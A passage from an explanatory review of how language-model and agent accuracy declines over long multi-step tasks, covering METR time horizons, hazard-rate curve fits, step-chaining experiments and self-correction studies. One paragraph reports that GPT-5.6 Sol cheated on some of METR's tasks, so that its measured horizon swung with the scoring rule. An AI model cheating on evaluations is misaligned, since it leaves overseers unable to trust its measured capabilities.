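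Other additions to the text caused errors. A block of irrelevant prose before each record made the count wrong in all 20 runs, but had no clear effect on the copying and adding. In another test, Serval repeated the task's rules before every record, as a developer might do to keep a model following them. All eight runs then contained a mistake about duplicates within the first 25 steps.

Serval notes that a running count is much easier to maintain than Sinha and colleagues' running total, which requires a lookup and a two-digit addition at every turn. The count's stability over 400 steps therefore does not contradict their results, but it shows that one part of a task can remain reliable while another gets worse.

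### Later steps that are harder anyway

Duplicate detection was the part of Serval's test that got worse during the run. Its hazard rate rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Part of the rise came from duplicates of records 150 or 300 steps back, which can occur only late in a run. The rest came from false alarms. The model wrongly reported a new code as a duplicate once in 3,860 chances in the first half and 39 times in 3,740 in the second, when there were many more old codes to confuse with the new one. Duplicates that appeared 5 or 40 records after the original were no harder to spot later on, which suggests that the model was not wearing out. It missed 7 of 120 of these before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it.

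*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the error at a late step comes from earlier mistakes. Each of its 967 questions has four linked parts. In one question, a model must name the author of the play *Candida* (Bernard Shaw), identify his country (Ireland), calculate how many three-person committees can be formed from seven people (35), and find the Irish party founded that many years before 1968 (Fine Gael). The researchers tested each step with the correct answers to the earlier steps, and again with the model's own answers.

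When models answered without written reasoning and worked from their own earlier answers, they failed the fourth step 33.0% of the time. When given correct earlier answers, they still failed it 28.3% of the time, far more often than the first three steps. Inherited mistakes therefore added 4.7 percentage points, and most of the fourth step's errors had other causes. Someone who saw only the chained results could easily have attributed the whole rise to accumulation. But errors have little room to accumulate over four steps, so the small difference can't be extrapolated to chains of hundreds.

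The separate scores also provide a check on the multiplication rule. With written reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered the four steps correctly 93.8%, 95.7%, 92.7% and 79.6% of the time. The product of these is 66%, while its score on whole questions was 71%. The difference may arise because the questions offer four choices, so a model can still guess correctly after a mistake. The step scores don't measure how well a model combines the steps. Averaged across models, when a model could answer all four steps separately, it got the whole question right only about 60% of the time without written reasoning. Written reasoning raised this by 21.9 points.

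### Lost values and wrong arithmetic

A model that gets a long calculation wrong may have miscalculated, used the wrong earlier value or skipped a step. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) studied these errors by giving 15 models written procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each procedure starts with two numbers, and each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values. They ran more than 55,000 evaluations on models ranging from 1.5 billion parameters to the 1.1 trillion of Kimi K2.5, but tested no commercial frontier models.

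Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. If step accuracy were constant, a model that completes 5 steps 63% of the time would get each step right about 91% of the time and complete 95 steps only 0.015% of the time. But the average combines strong and weak models, and easy and hard operations, so the strongest models on the easiest procedures can keep it well above zero at any length. The slower fall therefore does not mean that the models improved as they went along.

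Panda and colleagues conclude from three findings that many failures came from losing track of intermediate values, not just from arithmetic errors. Accuracy was 24 percentage points lower when a step could use values from up to seven steps back than when it used only the latest ones. The models more often wrote out too few steps when the procedure was longer. The share of outputs with a readable answer fell by 25 points as procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps. Even if every missing answer would have been right, that would explain only 25 of the 43 points by which accuracy fell, so wrong answers must explain the rest.

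The study also provides good evidence of miscalculation. Accuracy was 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, although all four require the same bookkeeping. The procedures are a hard test of arithmetic, since some multiplication results were above 10¹⁹⁰ and answers had to match to three decimal places. The study's measure of step-following counts the steps a model wrote without checking their values, so it cannot show whether the first error in a chain came from miscalculating or from losing track of a value.

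In *Parsing the Stream* (2026), agents had to total 120 values that appeared one at a time during a long task. Agents that updated a written total after each value were right in 26 of 30 runs. Agents that kept no running total and had to collect the values from the full history at the end were right in 7 of 30. The agents did their own adding in both conditions, so an inability to add cannot explain the difference. A 15-line program that kept the total for the agent succeeded in all 10 of its runs.

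Lost and outdated values also matter in ordinary data analysis. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on a series of questions about data, in which later questions build on earlier results. It attributes 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's to the length of the task rather than to faults in coding, planning or statistics. The most common of these length-related failures were turns in which the agent worked correctly from a wrong earlier result. Forgetting earlier information was less common.

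### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A public argument began in 2025 over whether such failures count as failures of reasoning. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues reported that thinking models solve small versions of a puzzle but fail once the puzzle gets long enough, and took this as a sign that the models' reasoning was partly an illusion. Panda and colleagues recount that the models could fail even when the researchers gave them the full solution procedure.

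Sinha and colleagues reply that the models in those experiments followed the correct plan for many steps before they failed, so they must have had the plan and failed to execute it. The models also failed when given the solution, which supports this reading, since help with planning would make little difference if planning was not the problem. The running-total test shows that execution errors alone can cause a collapse, but it does not prove that they were the cause in every puzzle.

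Output limits are another possible cause. Towers of Hanoi, one of the puzzles in the dispute, needs 32,767 moves with 15 disks. At ten tokens per move, the list of moves alone would take about 328,000 tokens, ten times the initial limit that Panda and colleagues set for their models. A model that stops at that limit has run out of space, so its failure isn't evidence about its reasoning. Meyerson and colleagues later used models to complete the puzzle with 20 disks by voting on each move, so models can carry out the procedure far beyond the length at which a single chain fails.

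Someone who relies on the answer gets a wrong one whether the model chose the wrong steps or carried out the right ones incorrectly, but the remedies differ. Better record-keeping, or a program that carries out the steps, can fix faulty execution but not a wrong choice of steps.

### Newer models on longer chains

In tests of more recent models, accuracy still falls with length, though it starts to fall later in the stronger ones. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) gave eight models sets of logical rules and facts and asked whether a statement followed from them. A problem's depth is the length of its longest chain of rules. Every rule and fact is needed, and a rule can have several conditions, so a problem of depth 22 takes far more than 22 steps and fills about 62,000 tokens. A standard logic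 program solves even the largest problems in half a second.

Half of the statements could be proved, so guessing scores 50%. Most models scored close to 50% beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best and stayed accurate up to depth 16, but fell to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 until depth 12 and was near chance at depth 22.

As problems got deeper, most models increasingly answered that the statement could not be proved, rather than guessing at random. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements, claiming that the text lacked support it actually contained. Correct answers were often poorly supported too. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements, but its reasoning summary identified the missing fact in only 34 of those cases.

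Al-Negheimish and colleagues also separated the effects of reasoning depth and text length by asking questions of different depths about the same rules. Four open models averaged 99% on the original depth-0 problems, which had about 133 tokens of text. On texts of about 2,600 tokens, they averaged 85.5% at depth 0 and 68% at depth 10, so longer text and deeper reasoning each lowered accuracy. Some failures again came from output limits, as the Qwen3.5 models often reached their 82,000-token limit before giving an answer, even at depth 10.

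*LongCoT*, a 2026 benchmark, has 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. The problems are short, but solving them takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Frontier models can do each step on its own, but when the benchmark was released, GPT 5.2 solved only 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Both models are now several releases old, so these scores are a baseline and don't measure what GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 can do.

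The score also depends heavily on how the model works. Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, used 500 easier problems from the same benchmark, of which GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% by itself. When they let it write programs and hand parts of a problem to other copies of itself, a method they had helped develop, its score rose to 50.6%. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. Many runs timed out because the model tried to search every possibility, and it rarely checked whether a copy had solved its part correctly.

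Another AI system, Claude Code, then read the runs and wrote a page of advice, which raised the overall score to 65.6%. Because the advice came from runs on the same problems, the gain on new problems could be smaller. Similar advice did not help GPT-5.2 when it worked in a single chain of thought. Zhang and Khattab suggest the model could recognise the right way to divide a problem but could not keep track of the parts in a chain of thought.

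*Openhagen Worlds*, a benchmark from late 2026 that simulates scientific investigations, covers more recent models. A frontier model at a very high reasoning setting solved most single questions and short investigations, but only 8 of 14 eight-stage investigations, while a reference solver solved 13. The researchers tried to make the tasks harder for GPT-6.1 Sol by adding hidden structure or more stages. It still solved at least 7 of 8 single questions with more hidden structure, but had more difficulty with investigations of 12 to 20 stages, which require memory and planning.

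In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs that simulate three-dimensional scenes in which each event has to cause the next. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 (the latter working through Claude Code) each scored about a fifth of what they had scored on short scenes. GPT-6 Astra's score fell least when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's software for running coding agents, so the tools around a model affected how much its score fell.

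## How success falls as whole tasks get longer

Most work that people give to agents does not divide neatly into steps, but researchers can still measure how success falls as whole tasks get longer. The best-known data of this kind come from METR, which measures a task's length by how long people take to do it.

### METR's time horizon

METR introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. METR hires skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. If it has no successful time for a task, a researcher estimates the length. Each model then attempts each task several times.

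For each model, METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls near h. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic.

METR notes that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The people METR timed had little background knowledge of each task, so a 2-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need less time.

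| Model | Date of METR's estimate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The original paper found that the horizon of the best models doubled every seven months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal cites The Information for this figure and for GPT-6 Astra's horizon.

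METR changed its tasks partly because they had become too easy for the models. Its January suite (METR, 2026) had 228 tasks, 31 of which took 8 hours or more, and METR later warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). A horizon of a working week on tasks that a program can score therefore does not imply the same horizon on research or policy analysis.

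Scoring decisions can affect the measured horizon even more than the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Discarding the runs that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to Research & Development World. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

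The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, each horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

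Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI systems by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

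### A half-life for agents

METR chose its curve because it fitted the data, without a theory of how agents fail. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher, proposed such a theory. Suppose an agent's hazard rate is constant, so that it has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has got. Success then halves with every additional horizon length:

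S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

This is the independent-error model, pⁿ, with human minutes in place of steps. It explains why an agent with a one-day horizon can't simply do a day's work twice to complete a two-day task. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also gives the same answer whether an analyst treats an hour's work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks, so nobody has to decide what a step is.

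If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it, the same ratio as for steps. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Overall, the half-life curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

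With a constant hazard rate and a doubling time of seven months, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50%. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be a little under two years.

People did not fit the half-life curve as well. They completed about half the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so the curve predicted 6.25% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also warned that differences in ability could explain the result, because even if each person had a constant hazard rate, the group's success rate would fall more slowly than any half-life curve. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on an agent's results.

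### Hazard rates that seem to fall

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis, which is the statistical study of how long things last before they fail. The curve is S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the half-life curve. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises with time, as it does for a machine that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so the longer something has lasted, the less likely it is to fail in the next moment.

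Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for humans was about 0.37. At k = 0.6, the hazard rate falls by 24% each time the working time doubles, and at 0.37 it falls by 35%. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout, but their k had hardly changed.

This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

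For the same 50% horizon, a lower k means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. Suppose an agent with k = 0.6 and a person with k = 0.37 have the same 50% horizon. On tasks four times as long as the horizon, the person succeeds 31% of the time and the agent 20%. On tasks a tenth as long as the horizon, the agent succeeds 84% of the time and the person 74%.

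### Why the 99% horizon is so uncertain

Many uses of an analysis require much more than a 50% chance that it is right. The table compares three curves for a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. METR's curve has a slope of 1.1, close to the value fitted for GPT-5 in the older data.

| | Half-life curve | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 93% | 84% | 93% |
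| Success on 10-hour tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 18% |
| 99% horizon | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds | 9.2 minutes |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves give similar success rates on tasks of 10 hours or more, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 18. On short tasks, the failure rate is roughly proportional to tᵏ on the Weibull curve and to tᵝ on the log-logistic curve. Reducing failures from 10% to 1% therefore requires a task about 46 times shorter if the exponent is 0.6, but only about 8 times shorter if it is 1.1. For the curves fitted to METR's data, Ord gives a Weibull 99% horizon that is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic one.

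The data do not show which curve is right. The log-logistic fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) compared how well several curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The Weibull and most versions of the log-logistic did about equally well.

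METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Failures on easy tasks affect even the 50% horizon. In one check, METR altered Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as passed. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, because the fitted curve became steeper without the few failures on easy tasks.

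### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026), Zhao builds a formal objection on Ord's warning about mixed difficulty. Zhao argues that curves like METR's cannot show that an agent's hazard rate falls during a task. Each task in METR's data has one length, so comparing 1-hour tasks with 8-hour tasks means comparing different tasks.

In an invented example, half the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The hazard rate is constant within each task, so the agent's chance of failing is always 50% per hour on a hard task and 4.2% per hour on an easy one.

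| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent failure rate per hour since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 95.8% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 91.7% | 58.4% | 19.9% |
| 4 hours | 6.3% | 84.1% | 45.2% | 12.0% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 70.7% | 35.5% | 5.8% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 50% | 25.0% | 4.3% |

The agent's failure rate on each half of the tasks never changes, but an analyst who saw only the combined success rates would conclude that the agent becomes about six times less likely to fail as it goes on. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half, so the combined curve gradually takes on the low failure rate of easy tasks.

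Zhao proves that any log-logistic curve with β no greater than 1, and any Weibull curve with k no greater than 1, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. Mixtures of tasks with rising hazard rates could also produce these curves. A fitted k of 0.6 therefore shows only that k within tasks is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazard rates and widely varying difficulty, a Weibull fit to the results gave k = 0.53, lower than Hamilton's typical estimate for agents.

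METR's tasks vary in how hard they are for a model, even when they take people similar amounts of time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. Such consistent results would be rare if GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon.

### What repeated runs add

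Running the same task twice helps separate differences between tasks from changes within them. In the invented example, the agent succeeds on 45.2% of 4-hour tasks. If the tasks were all equally hard, it would succeed twice on 20.4% of them. Because they vary in difficulty, it succeeds twice on 35.5%. It will probably solve an easy task again after solving it once.

That 35.5% is also the success rate for a single run on 8-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, two runs at 4 hours are exactly as likely to both succeed as one run is at 8 hours, whether the tasks are easy or hard. Zhao extends this to other hazard shapes, where the chance that two runs at length t both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t. Two successes at 4 hours are then as likely as one at about 5.7 hours if k is 2, which means the hazard rate rises, or one at 16 hours if k is 0.5. An analyst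 can therefore estimate k by finding the length at which one run succeeds as often as two runs at length t both do.

Zhao applied this method to METR's published runs and found no evidence that hazard rates fall. Across several hundred combinations of model and method of analysis, the 95% interval for k was never entirely below 1. For stronger models (horizons of at least 100 minutes), it was often entirely above 1, which would mean that the hazard rate rises. This was true of all five such models in METR's older data and nine of the ten in its newer data. But when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times, the counts fell to three of five and none of ten. The evidence against a falling hazard rate is therefore weak, but it does undermine the claim that METR's data show one.

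The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The hardest assumption to justify is what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the beginning of a long task is as hard as a complete short task. For example, the first two hours of a 4-hour task would carry the same risk as a 2-hour task. If long tasks are harder from the start, they fail more often, and the results can look the same as if the hazard rate rose later in the task. Zhao proves that data recording only whether each task succeeded usually cannot distinguish these two cases.

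### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested the prefix assumption with tasks that begin identically but end at different points. The model receives a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies the current value by the next number on one list and adds the next number on the other, and every value stays between 0 and 9. A 24-step problem is the first half of a 48-step problem. Zhao ran four experiments, each with 100 new problems and eight runs per problem at each length, and preregistered the main tests.

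In the pilot experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there. When the problem continued to step 48, it got the same 24 steps right in 573 of 800 runs, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. A second experiment used two settings for the randomness of the model's output, and the drops were 14.0 and 12.8 points. In a third, the drop was 9.5 points. The fourth used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in 96-step problems than in 48-step problems.

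Self-conditioning on mistakes in the additional steps is an unlikely explanation, because those steps come after the ones being compared. For Qwen3-8B, most of the extra failures occurred just before the point where the shorter problem would have ended. Among runs that were still correct after step 18, 1.8% failed in steps 19 to 24 if the problem ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% if it continued.

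A longer problem has longer lists in the prompt and requires the model to produce more answers. The third experiment separated these two changes by giving Qwen3-8B the long lists but asking for only the first 24 values. The longer lists accounted for a loss of 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more values accounted for 1.3 points, too few to distinguish from zero. An extra sentence in the prompt telling the model to stop after 24 values offset part of the loss. With gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for a little over half of the 31.5-point drop, and asking for more values accounted for a further 11.4 points. Some of those 11.4 points may come from the 69 of 800 runs at the longest length that had no readable answer. But even if all 69 had been correct on the shared steps, the total drop would have been at least 22.8 points.

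The effect also occurs when steps don't depend on each other. Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B lists of separate sums, and doubling the number of sums reduced accuracy on those that appeared in both the short and long lists by 3.6 points. Accuracy on the chains fell more, by 9.5 points. But the model made almost no errors on the shorter lists of separate sums, and on a scale that adjusts for this, the separate sums show the larger drop. It therefore remains unclear whether dependence makes the effect worse.

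The experiments also measured how the hazard rate changed within a run, without the prefix assumption. If the average hazard rate never rose, the share of runs that got all 48 steps right would be at least as large as the share of pairs of runs that both got the first 24 right. In the pilot it was 49.5 percentage points smaller, so risk built up faster in the second half for at least some problems. Starting a new request at step 25 with the correct value brought the failure rate back to about the level of a short problem. Restarting this way would be useful in practice, but someone would have to check the intermediate value first.

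This evidence comes from two small models and one artificial task without tools. The longer problems begin with longer inputs, which may not be true of long agent tasks, so the size of the effect could be quite different in METR's tasks.

### Twenty linked requests to a simulated service

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work closer to ordinary software jobs. The agents operate simulated online services through APIs, the interfaces that let programs request data or actions from one another. The researchers all work for Postman, which makes API tools. In one task, a nightly download has failed because an access token has expired, and the agent must renew the token, fetch the current reading and report it. To pass, an agent must both leave the system in the correct state and give the correct final answer. The benchmark has 241 single subtasks and 226 chains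 of up to 20 subtasks.

Across 19 models, with five runs per task, the average success rate was 92.9% on single subtasks and 74.4% on chains of 20 subtasks, excluding chains that no model ever completed. The excluded chains may be very hard, or their instructions may omit something the scoring program requires. Including them lowers the rate to 60.9%.

The independent-error model predicts a much steeper fall than the one observed. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, so the model predicts that it would complete about 35% (0.949²⁰) of 20-subtask chains. It completed 72.7%, even with the chains that no model completed counted in the total. For all models together on the clean chains, the prediction was 41.4%, 33 percentage points below the actual rate. At two subtasks, the prediction almost matched the result.

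Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is selective grading. A chain's score depends on the final subtask and the earlier results that later work needs, so an agent need not complete all 20 subtasks perfectly. Successful runs on the clean 20-subtask chains took a median of only 14 tool calls. The second is correlated competence. A model that can handle the early parts of a simulated service tends to handle the later parts too, so its failures cluster instead of compounding with each subtask.

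The researchers did not measure how much each explanation contributes, but selective grading might account for much of the 33-point gap. If a chain effectively required only six subtasks to succeed, each at 94.9%, independence would predict 73%, almost exactly GPT-5.5's result. Multiplying single-subtask rates also counts the risk of a bad final answer 20 times, because each subtask run alone needs its own final answer, while a chain needs only one at the end. The gap therefore shows that multiplying those rates predicts the chain score badly, but it is not a clean test of whether the errors are independent.

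Final answers were the main weakness. Of the 219 failed runs on clean 20-subtask chains, 169 (77%) left the system in the correct state and failed only because the final answer had a wrong value, lacked a field or was never submitted in the required form. But 167 of those 169 came from two of the simulated services. Something about those tasks caused the failures, so the 77% is not a general rate at which agents do the work correctly and then fail on the final answer.

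Repeated runs again show large differences in difficulty between tasks. GPT-5.4-mini, the weakest model, passed 68.5% of runs. If every task were equally hard for it, it would pass all five runs on 15% of tasks and at least one run on 99.7%. It actually passed all five on 42.2%, and no model passed at least one run on more than 92.3%. Across models, the share of tasks with at least one success in five ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3%, while the share with five successes ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. A test that credits the best of five attempts would therefore make the models look nearly equal. Passing every time matters when an agent sends orders or changes records, because a failed attempt may have effects that a later success does not undo.

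### What remains of the independent-error model

Failures are largely concentrated in particular tasks, which is the clearest departure from the independent-error model. Zhao reports, from an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected under independence. An average success rate can therefore be a poor guide to an agent's chance on a particular task. In the invented mixture, the average for 4-hour tasks was 45%, but the agent's chance on each task was either 6% or 84%.

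The pⁿ model can also underestimate or overestimate success, so it is not a safe lower or upper limit. Multiplying average success rates makes long tasks look too hard when some tasks are much easier than others. Using step accuracy from short tasks makes long ones look too easy if the same steps become harder inside a longer task, as they did in Zhao's experiments. It is still unknown whether the hazard rate rises or falls within real agent tasks, because METR's data include only how each run ended.

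Testers have to measure high reliability directly, because the 99% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on one kind of task, a tester would need 299 independent runs without a failure.

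## How well a model checks its own work

In Zhao's experiments, restarting from a correct intermediate value brought the failure rate back down, but someone had to check the value first. The easiest checker to use is the model that produced it. In self-verification, a model judges whether its own answer or step is correct. Developers use this to filter answers and to decide which ones the model should revise.

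### Noticing, locating and repairing an error

To correct the clinic's estimate, the model would have to notice that $59,136 is wrong, trace the mistake to the conversion from watts to kilowatts, and replace 30 kW with 3 kW. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested these three self-correction abilities separately on 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems.

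| Model | Wrong answers | Noticed | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired almost three times as many errors as it noticed. A model that solves a problem again may get it right without identifying what went wrong. GPT-3.5's 82% detection score is hard to interpret because Li tested detection only on wrong answers, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. Two of the three models did worse when given their own guess at the faulty step as a hint, perhaps because the guess was often wrong. These are old models, and DeepSeek-Chat made too few errors for a firm comparison.

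Models locate errors in their reasoning better when the reasoning is clearly divided. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a model writes its reasoning as separate thoughts, picks out the first wrong one and continues from the last correct one. In tests on eight models, this worked better than searching an undivided chain, and larger models located errors more precisely.

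### Before and after reinforcement learning

Early studies reported large gains from asking a model to review its answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of these gains depended on using the correct answers to stop the review once the model was right. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With this stopping rule, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

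Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that Gemini 1.5 Flash became less accurate when it tried to correct its own answers to competition mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because it corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%. Training it on examples of successful corrections helped little. The model either learned to fix the mistakes in the examples but not its own new ones, or learned to leave its first answer almost unchanged.

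Kumar and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model to revise its own first attempts, with extra reward for improving them. Second attempts had lowered accuracy by 11.2 percentage points before this training, and they raised it by about 4.4 points afterwards.

Reasoning models now review their work within the chain of thought without a separate request. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight such models wrote after first reaching an answer, using 3,427 chains from each model. More than 90% of the later passages only confirmed the previous answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This extra reasoning used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Training other models on chains with more of this reasoning made them more accurate, almost entirely because their first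 answers improved.

Models also recheck intermediate steps. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to classify these rechecks and found that 85–95% only confirmed earlier work. This doesn't show that rechecking is wasteful, because even a perfect checker would confirm most steps if most were correct. If 5–15% of rechecks find a real error, models may be choosing fairly well which steps to recheck. Neither study reports the share of errors that rechecking misses, which matters most to someone relying on the answer.

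Asking for a separate second pass can still help, especially when an answer is easy to test. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave models logical formulas and asked for true-or-false values that would satisfy them. Such values are hard to find but easy to check by substituting them into the formula. On a second pass, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 74% of its wrong answers without making any right ones wrong, raising its accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%. On multiple-choice reasoning problems, the same model corrected 20% of its wrong answers but made 38% of its right ones wrong, and its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

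Open-ended work has no simple test of correctness. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models were given tasks that included writing items for a reasoning test without copying existing ones. When they failed, reflected and tried again, they repeated the same kind of failure 85% of the time. Reasoning models gained no more from reflection than other models did.

### What a passed check is worth

To know how much to trust an answer that has passed a check, one needs three numbers. Let π be the share of answers that are correct before checking, a the share of correct answers that the check accepts, and b the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. A share πa of all answers is correct and passes, while a share (1 − π)b is wrong and passes. The chance that a passed answer is correct is therefore:

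P(correct given pass) = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 700 of them correct, and then checks each one. If it accepts 95% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, it accepts 665 correct answers and 120 wrong ones, so 85% of the accepted answers are correct. If it accepts only 5% of the wrong answers, or 15, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises to 98%.

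| Correct before the check | Correct after a pass, b = 40% | Correct after a pass, b = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 70% | 85% | 98% |
| 37% | 58% | 92% |
| 10% | 21% | 68% |

All rows use a = 95%. The third row starts from 37%, the chance that a 100-step chain is correct if each step is 99% accurate and errors are independent. The same check gives less assurance on longer or harder tasks because more of the answers being checked are wrong.

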